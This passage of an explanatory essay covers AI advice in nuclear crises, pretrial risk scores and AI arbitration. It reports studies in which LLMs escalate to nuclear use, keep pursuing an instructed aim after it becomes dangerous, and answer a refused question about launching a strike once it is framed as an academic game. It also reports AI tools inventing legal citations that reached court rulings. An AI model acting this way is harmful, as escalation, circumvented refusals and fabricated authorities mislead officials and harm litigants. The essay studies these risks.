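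League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, got a very different result with looser rules. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they let AI players describe their own moves and set their own aims in a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The players found ways out of the crisis, even when one side had extra nuclear weapons. But the game turned nuclear when the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times and can't say whether the aims or the free choice of moves explains the different result. If the aims do, relying on AI advice in a real crisis carries considerable danger, because an LLM may keep pursuing the aim in its instructions after it has become too dangerous, whereas Kennedy could give it up.

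Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that AI models escalate because of their training data. Classic books on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve, and governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter enemies. Officials express their doubts in private, so models can't learn from them. League and Dawson think that running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, while varying the aims and the types of move, could show how much the game itself contributes to escalation.

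The language and framing of a prompt can change a model's decision even when the strategic situation stays the same. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, told models that their leaders expected to win a game in which a nuclear strike would bring certain victory without retaliation. When Claude Sonnet 4.6's side was already far ahead, the model launched in 40% of games in English and never in Japanese. In a follow-up test, telling the model to write out its analysis in English raised the English rate to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese about the same English prompt brought the rate down to 37%. Five of the nine models launched in most games in every language. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a strike, and answered only when Touchent presented it as a move in an academic game.

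AI models can give different advice when asked the same question again. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise real countries in 151 invented scenarios, repeating each version of a question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions. In the scenarios about escalation, models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

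Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time on a given question. An official who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once, so an official who wants support for a threat may only have to keep asking. Making the output less random would help, but consistent advice is not necessarily cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

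Such tests can show that a model is unstable or easy to steer, which is a good reason not to rely on it, but they can't establish that its advice is good. Jensen and colleagues had no expert answers to compare with the models' answers, and their multiple-choice questions left out sensible responses such as asking for more information. These studies also didn't measure how a real leader would respond to a model's recommendation. Panda and Reddie argue that games between LLMs provide data about LLMs, not about human crises. Repeating a game a thousand times doesn't solve this, because it only measures the model's bias more precisely.

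*Position* (Matlin, 2026) argues that no wargame using LLMs should inform policy without an auditable safety case, and that for now such games should be used to stress-test AI advisers. This is a stricter standard than governments apply to games with human players. Proud Prophet, an American wargame in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation, according to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025). The stricter standard seems justified because the players in Proud Prophet could explain their choices afterwards, whereas an LLM's explanation may not match what produced its answer.

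### The false alarm of 1983

A president who learns of incoming missiles may have only minutes to respond. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six. Supporters of AI advice say it could identify a threat faster than people can and list possible responses. A discussion published by Lawfare, an American outlet on law and security, presents this argument but counters that automated systems failed several times during the Cold War and people chose not to escalate.

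The standard example is the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a malfunction because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars did not confirm the launches. The system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and Soviet leaders would probably have waited for radar confirmation, but his report kept a false alarm from reaching them in a very tense month.

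Arithmetic shows why doubt was reasonable. Suppose a warning system gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and catches 99% of real attacks. If the chance of a surprise attack on any given day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 0.1% chance of being real. If a political crisis raises the daily chance to one in 1,000, the same alarm is about 50% likely to be real. The chance that an alarm is real therefore depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. An LLM that summarises intelligence reports could change that estimate even if it has no connection to the warning system.

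Software could apply some of Petrov's reasoning, for example by checking every satellite alarm against radar. Doubt about the system itself is harder to automate. An LLM trained on accounts of that night might well suggest that the satellites were wrong, but the next false alarm will probably have a different cause.

People have also come close to disaster through their own mistakes. On the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy-plane pilot got lost near the North Pole and flew into Soviet airspace. Both sides sent up fighters, and the American ones carried nuclear missiles. The same day, a Soviet submarine captain who thought war might have begun reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, until another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training scenario got into the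 live system. In 1995, Norway told Russia it was going to launch a scientific rocket, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews, and President Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase activated.

Modern navigation would have kept the pilot on course, and an AI system could easily have matched the Norwegian notice to the rocket. Independent sensors exposed the error in 1979 and 1983, and a second officer did so on the submarine. These cases suggest using AI, with its own sources of information, as an extra check on human and machine warnings. They are weak evidence that people can always be trusted to hold back because, as Payne notes, history includes only nuclear crises that ended without nuclear use.

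### Promises of human control

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, jointly affirmed the need for this control. China published a similar account of the meeting, but it was unclear whether further talks would follow, according to *Tarihi adım*, a Turkish-language news report from Diyalog Gazetesi.

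The next month, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The statement carries no penalties, and it deals more with carrying out a decision than with reaching one. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear review had gone further by promising a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well. A later administration can drop that promise without asking Congress. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, that the Pentagon seemed to have no standing guidance on using AI in nuclear command and control.

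Presidents Trump and Xi discussed a broader commitment in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The understanding covers both conventional and nuclear operations, but it appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according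 to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

A government could keep all these promises and still let AI shape most of a nuclear decision. Suppose one system combines satellite and radar data and reports a 96% chance of an attack. An LLM then summarises the enemy's intentions and drafts three responses, and the president picks one within six minutes. The president has made the decision without being able to check the 96% figure or ask what the LLM left out. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy expert at Princeton, says very short timelines may give military planners stronger incentives to rely on AI (quoted in Jacobs, *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*).

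The promises also barely cover conventional attacks that threaten nuclear forces. An AI-generated target list might include a radar or command bunker that also serves an enemy's nuclear weapons, and the enemy could interpret its destruction as the start of a nuclear war. An officer's approval of the strike would satisfy the Shenzhen understanding even if the officer did not know about the site's nuclear role.

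The United States and China have made more practical progress on handling accidents. At a September 2026 summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In Payne's games, a model could not tell whether its opponent had escalated by accident or on purpose. The channel would let a government say that a drone or software had acted without orders, though the other side would still have to decide whether to believe it.

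## Predicting risk in bail, sentencing and parole

Courts make similar decisions thousands of times a day, so they have more chances to check advice and learn from it than leaders facing a nuclear crisis, which is rare. A bail judge decides whether a person charged with a crime waits for trial at home or in jail, often by setting cash bail, a deposit the person must pay to get out. A sentencing judge chooses the punishment after a conviction, and a parole board decides whether a prisoner can leave early under supervision. Each decision depends partly on what the person will do when free, so many American courts use a risk score, an estimate of how likely someone is to miss court or be arrested again.

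### From a criminal record to a recommendation

Dozens of American jurisdictions give bail judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which is easy to follow because its weights are public. A foundation now called Arnold Ventures paid researchers to build it. According to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019), they gathered 1.5 million records from nearly 300 jurisdictions, kept about 750,000, and searched hundreds of facts for the ones that best predicted trouble before trial. The nine they chose cover age, the current charge and the criminal record, but not race, sex, jobs or housing. The researchers then used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate how much each fact changed the odds of each outcome, and rounded the results to whole points.

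Suppose the police arrest a 22-year-old for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, one earlier conviction for a misdemeanour (a minor crime) and one missed court date last year. The points in the table follow *PSA Scoring Grids*, a chart from NACDL, an association of American defence lawyers.

| Fact | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending charge | 1 | 3 | 1 |
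| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Under 23 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 4 of 7 | 7 of 13 | 2 of 7 |
| Final score | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | No violence flag |

In the developers' records, 48% of people with his new-arrest score of 5 were arrested again before trial, and 31% of people with his missed-court score of 4 failed to appear. If he had been arrested just after his 23rd birthday, he would have had two fewer points, which would have lowered his new-arrest score to 4. The records show that 30% of people with that score were arrested again.

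APPR's official guide, *How the PSA Works*, tells each court system to write its own table matching scores to release conditions, so two counties can recommend different conditions for the same defendant. The officials who write the table decide how much risk their community should accept. The judge may then accept, change or ignore the recommendation.

COMPAS, a commercial tool, works in a similar way, but its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), treats the weights as a trade secret. The tool combines a person's criminal file with an interview and produces three scores from 1 to 10, for misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. *Psychological AI* reports that COMPAS uses more than 130 variables and that American courts have consulted it for over a million defendants.

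Neither tool is modern AI. *Man and Machine*, a review of research on courts (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), found that most risk tools in use rely on older statistics, and that COMPAS appears to be close to a weighted sum. These tools refine the points that Ernest Burgess gave to Illinois parolees in 1928. The one exception the review identified is Pennsylvania's parole board, which uses a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. Richard Berk, a statistician who helped develop the system, reported in 2017 that it changed which prisoners the board released but had little effect on how many, and that new arrests appeared to fall. In simulations, machine learning beats the older methods only sometimes, probably because a criminal record contains few facts for it to combine.

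### How well the scores predict

Researchers usually measure how well these tools rank people by risk using the area under the curve (AUC), which Blattner and Nelson also used for credit scores. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. One review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, found values from 0.64 to 0.73. At 0.70, when a tool compares someone who gets into trouble with someone who does not, it ranks the wrong person as riskier 30 times in 100. Local results can be lower. A test of the PSA in Pierce County, reported in APPR's *PSA Research*, found 0.61 for new arrests.

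A tool can rank people fairly well and still be wrong about most of those it ranks highest. Only 11.1% of defendants with the PSA's top score for violence, about one in nine, were arrested for a violent offence while free. Even if jail prevented every such crime, the threshold rule would justify jailing everyone with that score only if one violent crime were more than eight times as bad as one needless detention. Some people would accept that ratio for murder, but few would for a minor assault.

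Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime. Police never learn of many crimes, and the number they record depends on where they patrol, so a score trained on arrests partly predicts police activity. Missed court dates are a better test because the court records them itself.

### Are the scores better than judges?

Comparing a score with a judge's decisions is hard because researchers see outcomes only for people whom judges release. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. A judge releases 60 of them, and the police rearrest 12 (20%). If the other 40 are just as risky, releasing everyone would lead to 20 arrests. But the judge may have jailed those 40 for something that the file omits, such as a threat against a witness. If half of them would have been arrested, the total would be 32. Nobody can tell from the records which figure is right. This is called the selective labels problem,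 and lenders face it too. The PSA's developers also used data only on people who had been released at some point before trial.

One way to avoid the problem is to test people and algorithms on the same written cases, whose outcomes are known. A 2018 experiment found that untrained people recruited online predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result. But algorithms predicted better than people on three other datasets, and their lead was largest when participants did not learn straight away whether each guess was right. Judges don't get immediate feedback either. However, the participants saw only a short list of relevant facts, while a judge also has lawyers' arguments, police reports and the defendant's demeanour to consider.

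*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studied real bail decisions in New York City, using a machine-learning model trained on defendants' records. Courts there assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. If a lenient judge releases 90% of defendants and a strict one releases 80%, the model can start with everyone the lenient judge released and jail the riskiest until only 80% are free. Because all of these people were in fact released, their behaviour is known, and the result can be compared with the strict judge's record. The study had to make assumptions about how people jailed even by lenient judges would have behaved, and it tried several.

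"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" simulated bail decisions and found that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no increase in jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime, while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, so the first figure is not an estimate of the fall in offences such as robbery. No court has tried the policy, and judges may have had aims that the simulation left out.

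The study's findings about judges are more robust than its estimates of the possible gains. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Strict judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk instead of starting with the most dangerous. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, often releasing high-risk people arrested for something minor and treating low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Even a model trained only to copy the judges' decisions did better than the judges, probably because it wasn't affected by whatever had distracted them on the day.

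Two later studies weaken the case for replacing judges. Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the New York data with fewer assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Using an algorithm for the cases where they went wrong improved results, but replacing every decision had mixed effects, depending on how society weighs jail against crime. In a study of 62 judges, Victoria Angelova and colleagues found that some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. The better judges seemed to use facts missing from the score well, such as aggravating details of the alleged offence. The weaker ones jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which does little to predict how they will behave.

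### What happens when judges see a score

A good score helps only if it changes decisions for the better, and the strongest test of that took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. From 2017 to 2019, researchers randomly chose half of first court hearings and gave the judge the PSA's scores and recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 of the cases. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation 70% of the time when they hadn't seen it and 75.5% of the time when they had, so seeing it probably changed about one decision in 18. Reviews, including Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's, often misreport the 70% as how often judges followed the advice.

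Those changes made no significant difference to the judge's errors. Using the PSA alone would probably have been worse, because it would have set cash bail for more people who would have behaved well. Llama 3, an LLM released in 2024, was also harsher than the judge when given the PSA's facts. Much stronger models exist now, but they would get the same short list of facts.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the trial's final report, also found no improvement. In the group with PSA advice, 28% of defendants were arrested again, compared with 27% in the group without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly. Judges had responded to the scores, and among people with a score of 5 for new arrests, the share released without bail fell from 58% to 45%.

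Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations. The PSA did not sort people well in Dane County, where the rate of missed court dates rose only slightly from the lowest scores to the highest. They also estimated that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without bail but behave if they had to pay a small deposit. If that is right, even a perfect prediction could not have helped much, because the other 95% would act the same way whichever option the judge chose.

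*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) argues that risk scores measure the wrong thing. A score estimates what a person will do if released with no conditions, but a judge needs to know how much bail would change that. Some people will behave and others will reoffend whether or not bail is set. Bail stops a third group from offending but causes a fourth group to offend, perhaps because they lose a job while trying to raise the money. Suppose 100 defendants each have a 40% risk, and bail would stop five of them from reoffending. Setting bail for everyone would prevent five arrests, leave 35 and impose a cost on 60 people who were never a threat. The risk score does not distinguish the five people whose behaviour bail would change from the 35 who would reoffend anyway.

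The same paper reports a second trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. Judges made the first decision from paper files, without a hearing. They were harsher than the tool, whereas judges in Dane County were more lenient than it. The Utah judges released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they did not have the PSA, and 23.6% when they did. Imai and colleagues show that whether this was an improvement depends on how bad someone thinks cash bail is. Giving judges a score can therefore make one court stricter and another more lenient.

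From the early 2000s, Virginia gave sentencing judges a score meant to identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges relied on it less over time, with no sign that they were becoming too trusting of it. When judges departed from its advice, they were more lenient towards young, married or employed defendants and gave Black defendants longer sentences. Following the tool strictly would probably have sent fewer people to prison, but with slightly more reoffending and relatively longer sentences for the young. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes the study's warning that reducing bias in a score "will not necessarily reduce bias in use".

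*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges considered invented cases. Seeing a risk estimate lowered the chance that they would jail a wealthy defendant from 59.5% to 44.4%, but raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for a relatively poor defendant. The judges may have seen the same risk as a reason for treatment if the defendant was wealthy and for prison if the defendant was poor. The effect in court could be smaller, because decisions about invented cases have no real consequences.

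Taken together, studies of real courts find only small reductions in jailing and reoffending after courts adopt a risk assessment tool. More than half of the studies in the main meta-analysis had a serious risk of bias, usually because courts adopted the tool alongside other reforms or because the groups being compared already differed. The randomised trials avoided these problems, and the one in Dane County found no effect.

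### Why fairness measures conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, the tool had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates, so a high score meant the same thing for both groups. Both claims were largely right. When two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool that makes mistakes cannot satisfy both standards at once.

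An example with 1,000 people in each group shows why. In group A, 50% will reoffend, and in group B, 20% will. In both groups, 60% of the people the tool flags as high risk reoffend, and the tool flags 60% of all those who reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People who will not | 500 | 800 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 120 |
| All people flagged, if 60% of them reoffend | 500 | 200 |
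| Harmless people flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Share of harmless people flagged | 40% | 10% |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. No bias in the tool is needed to produce this. If r is a group's reoffending rate, the share of harmless people flagged is

catch rate × (1 − precision) / precision × r / (1 − r).

Suppose that, in each of two groups, 60% of the people a tool flags go on to reoffend, and the tool flags 60% of those who reoffend. The share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged is then 0.4 × r / (1 − r), where r is the group's reoffending rate. This share is 40% when r is 50% and 10% when r is 20%. It is the same for both groups only if they reoffend at the same rate or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

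A court could give up one of the other standards instead. It could raise the threshold for group A until the tool flagged only 10% of harmless people there. If precision stayed at 60%, the tool would flag 125 people in group A and catch 75 of the 500 who reoffend, or 15%, compared with 60% in group B. A higher threshold would usually make the flags more precise, so the tool would catch more than 15%, but flagged people in the two groups would no longer be equally likely to reoffend. Fewer people in group A would be wrongly detained, and their neighbours, who are often the victims, would be less well protected.

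Data cannot settle which standard matters most. Someone awaiting trial would care about the chance that a harmless person is jailed, while a judge needs a given score to indicate the same risk for everyone. The arithmetic applies to human judges too, but nobody publishes their error rates, so the conflict usually goes unnoticed. The reoffending rates may also be misleading, because if the police watch group A's neighbourhoods more closely, some of the gap between 50% and 20% comes from policing.

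The conflict between measures of fairness matters less when a false positive does little harm. Flagging 40% of the harmless people in a group would waste a little money if a high score led to a text message the day before a hearing, or a lift to court, but it is a serious injustice if a high score leads to jail. Courts that cannot agree on a measure of fairness can therefore still agree to use the scores to help people before using them to detain people.

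### Punishing people for what others do

Even a fair and accurate score is a prediction about one person based on what other people did. Wisconsin's corrections department, which uses COMPAS, warned its staff that someone young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision, will score medium or high for risk of violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. Insurers also judge people this way when they charge all young drivers more, but prison is a far more serious consequence than a higher premium. Critics argue that a court should punish people for what they have done, not for belonging to a group that often reoffends.

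Defenders of the scores reply that judges already predict, and do so less consistently. A judge who jails a man because "people with this record always run" is also reasoning from a group, but without counting how many of them do. British research on bail found that a simple rule using two factors best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the judges tested, although judges generally claim to weigh many. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites evidence that some American judges consistently impose harsher bail conditions than others in similar cases. A defendant's freedom then depends partly on which courtroom has a space that morning, which is no more specific to the defendant than a score.

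The reply is strong for bail, where the law requires a prediction and the choice is between better and worse ones. It is much weaker for the length of a sentence, which also depends on blame. For example, the PSA adds two points for being under 23, because young people are arrested more often, but many judges treat youth as a reason for mercy. When Virginia's judges ignored the risk score, they were partly showing young defendants this mercy. If a court gave a young defendant a longer sentence because his youth raised his risk score, it would punish him more for something that makes him less to blame.

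A defendant also needs a chance to show that he differs from others with the same record. A tool with nine fixed inputs can't consider a new job or a sister who will drive him to court, but a judge can. That is a good reason to keep a judge in the process, as long as the judge uses such facts well, and Angelova's results suggest that only some judges do.

### The Loomis case

Eric Loomis raised many of these objections in court. Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied any part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report for the sentencing judge included his COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales, and a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. The judge ruled out probation,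 citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

Loomis argued that using COMPAS denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedures. He said that he could not check its secret formula, that the scores described a group instead of him, and that they took account of his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It said that he could check the answers about his record that went into the scores, such as his 12 earlier arrests, and argue that the scores were wrong, and that the judge had weighed other facts about him as an individual. The court also reasoned that because men reoffend more often than women, a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both.

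The court still limited how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely in the community. Judges must give reasons for the sentence other than the score. Every report with a COMPAS score must carry warnings, including that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not individuals, and that some studies suggest they overstate the risk posed by minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

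These limits are hard to apply. A person who cannot live safely in the community usually goes to prison, so a judge who uses a score to assess safety has largely used it to decide on prison too. The court was reassured that the sentencing judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. This is weak evidence, because judges, like anyone, cannot reliably tell what influenced them, and a record of 12 arrests gives a judge plenty of other reasons to cite afterwards. Wisconsin could instead apply the SCHUFA ruling's test of how closely decisions follow the score in practice, by comparing the sentences of people with similar records but different scores.

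The warning about secrecy does not make the formula easier to challenge. Loomis could see that his record was correct, but not how much his age or each arrest had added to his scores, so he could not show that the tool had given any of them too much weight. The PSA's weights are public, so any defendant can work out in a few minutes how much each factor added, and the PSA ranks people about as well as the other tools. Courts therefore gain little or no accuracy by using a secret score.

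## Language models as judges and arbitrators

A risk score gives a judge one number, but the judge still has to read the file, settle the facts and write the decision. An LLM can attempt all of this. Given a contract, the parties' letters and the relevant law, it will produce a ruling on who should win and how much the loser owes, with reasons in the style of a judgment. Private arbitration has gone further with LLMs than public courts have. The parties to an arbitration agree to be bound by a private person's decision, so they can also agree to unusual ways of reaching it.

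### A dispute over unpaid wiring

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit founded in 1926, offers an AI Arbitrator for construction disputes between two parties that can be settled from documents, without hearing witnesses, according to its *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports that claims can be worth up to $25,000. For example, an electrical firm and a builder could agree to use the service if the firm claims $18,000 for wiring a block of flats and the builder replies that the work was late and partly defective.

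The electrical firm files its claim and pays $2,500, which covers the administration and a human arbitrator. The builder has ten business days to respond. The parties then send in their arguments, evidence and legal sources in three rounds of ten days each, according to Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*

The software describes each exhibit and summarises each side's claims, and the parties correct any errors, such as a summary that gives 30 May as the date the wiring was finished when the firm's records show 3 May. The software proposes a human arbitrator, whom either party may reject. It then writes a fuller account of the case, with a timeline and a list of issues, and both sides comment on it.

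The arbitrator reads the summaries and comments, then confirms which issues the software should analyse, such as whether the builder's own late deliveries excused the delay. The software analyses each issue and, after any comments from the arbitrator, drafts an award that may include damages and legal costs. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it.

The American Arbitration Association explains on its *AI Arbitrator* page that the parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award. The electrical firm can therefore correct a wrong date but not a wrong reading of the clause on late completion. It also cannot find out later whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it unchanged. Mondaq notes that the association has published no firm guidance on how closely the arbitrator must review the AI's work.

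The association built the tool with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm, and trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards, according to Mondaq's *International Arbitration*. Experts also labelled examples for it. Past awards are a good source for common disputes over late or defective work, but they also reflect the habits of their arbitrators. If those arbitrators tended to favour builders over subcontractors, the tool's drafts may too.

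The association estimates from early testing that the service cuts costs by 35% to 45% and time by 20% to 25% compared with ordinary arbitration on documents. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had not issued its first award by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. A party that expects to lose or benefits from delay has little reason to agree. The modest time saving is believable, though, because parties who use all the time allowed spend about 44 days on their filings, and drafting the award faster can't shorten that.

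The association next plans to take on the many, mostly small disputes between health insurers and providers. As of May 2026, no court had ruled on whether to enforce an award made this way.

Other companies would remove the human arbitrator. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, present Arbitrus.ai, a private arbitrator that automates the whole decision. They say that it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000, but they are also selling it. It could not replace arbitrators in France, where the law allows only a natural person to serve as one.

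### Estonia's robot judge and other court tools

The best-known AI judge, Estonia's "robot judge" for small claims, does not exist. *Wired* magazine reported in March 2019 that Estonia was designing one, and people still cite the story as fact. The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) called the article misleading and denied that the public sector had ever had such a project or even the ambition.

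AI Justice Atlas' *Estonia* (2026) describes the country's semi-automated procedure for debts of up to €8,000. A creditor enters the details of the debt, and a computer uses them to generate an order to pay. In 2022, the department that handles these orders dealt with about half of the country's civil cases. The procedure works because most debtors do not dispute what they owe, and those who do can object and have a court consider the case. Nobody weighs arguments in the procedure itself, so it does not need a robot judge. It can fail a debtor who has a good defence but misses the notice, perhaps after moving house.

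Courts elsewhere use software at different stages of a case.

| Country | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Issues an order to pay a debt | The debtor can object and take the dispute to court |
| Germany | Frankfurt's tool for airline compensation cases assembles passages from earlier judgments | The judge decides first, then chooses the passages |
| Taiwan | A system announced in 2023 drafts judgments in drink-driving and simple fraud cases | The judge edits the draft and decides |
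| China | Finds similar cases and recommends a sentence | The judge decides, though some systems flag unusual sentences |
| Brazil | The Supreme Court's Maria system, launched in 2024, summarises cases and drafts reports | Justices and their staff revise the text |

These tools differ most in whether the judge decides before or after seeing the machine's text. In Frankfurt the judge has already decided, so the software mainly saves typing. A Taiwanese judge who opens a finished draft has to find a reason to change it, as a dispatcher does with an order that is already filled in. The Chinese systems add some pressure to conform, because a judge whose sentence triggers a warning may have to justify the sentence. China's Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI must not decide cases in place of judges.

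Courts adopt these tools largely because they have too much work. Brazil had roughly 80 million pending cases when its Supreme Court introduced Maria. Speakers at a Stanford conference said that some U.S. state judges handle more than 100 cases in a morning and that three-quarters of U.S. litigants have no lawyer (Saxena, 2026, *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*). They also said that over 60% of federal judges had used AI at least once.

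AI also adds to the backlog. Vos (2026), in *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*, reports that more people bring cases now that an LLM can draft their papers. Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Master of the Rolls, the senior civil judge of England and Wales, sees this as better access to justice. His colleagues found that people without lawyers often file better arguments than they used to. But courts have to process the extra cases, which increases the pressure to use AI on the judge's side as well.

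The case for machine decisions is strongest for disputes that no judge would otherwise hear. A cleaner who is owed $900 will probably give up if recovering it would cost more than that, so the machine should be compared with no decision at all rather than with a careful human judge. eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them reportedly without human intervention, and few of those buyers and sellers would have gone to court.

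### Invented cases in real rulings

LLMs sometimes produce convincing references to court decisions that do not exist. Lawyers were the first to get into trouble for this. Harry Surden, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told the Stanford conference that there have been at least 1,000 recorded incidents of lawyers filing invented citations in American federal courts. Judges usually catch them because the other side has a strong motive to check. When the error is in the ruling, the losing party has to pay for an appeal to get it corrected.

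In June 2025 a Georgia appeal court threw out a divorce order because it relied on cases that didn't exist. The trial judge had apparently signed a draft by the husband's lawyer. In July two American federal judges, one in New Jersey and one in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, and later told the Senate that an intern and a law clerk had used AI. Saxena reports that in March 2026 a California appeal court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the parties' citations.

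The clearest case is an arbitration in which a group representing medical clinics in Quebec claimed CAD 1,225,000 from a health authority, which replied that the claim had missed a 90-day deadline. The sole arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, agreed with the health authority in August 2025. Every legal source in his award was fictitious, including three court decisions and a scholarly article. On 22 April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award for delegation to AI. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment on such grounds.

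Jeanniot said that he had written his own decision and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. If so, the tool did not choose the winner. But a losing party reads the sources in an award to judge whether the decision was lawful, and these sources had played no part in the decision. The court reasoned that an arbitrator may use AI for support, as a judge uses a law clerk, but that the reasoning must remain the arbitrator's own. It added that minor or peripheral use of AI would not usually be enough to annul an award. The tool may have saved Jeanniot a few hours of research, but the parties lost more than eight months and had to start again with a new arbitrator.

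Invented citations are among the easier failures to prevent, because software can check every citation in a draft against a database of real cases in seconds. Vos does not consider them an argument against LLMs, since anyone who signs unchecked work deserves the blame, whoever or whatever produced it. Misdescriptions of real cases are harder to detect. In one federal appeal, a lawyer's AI tool cited real cases but invented quotations from them. Checking only that the cases existed would not have caught this.

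### How language models decide test cases

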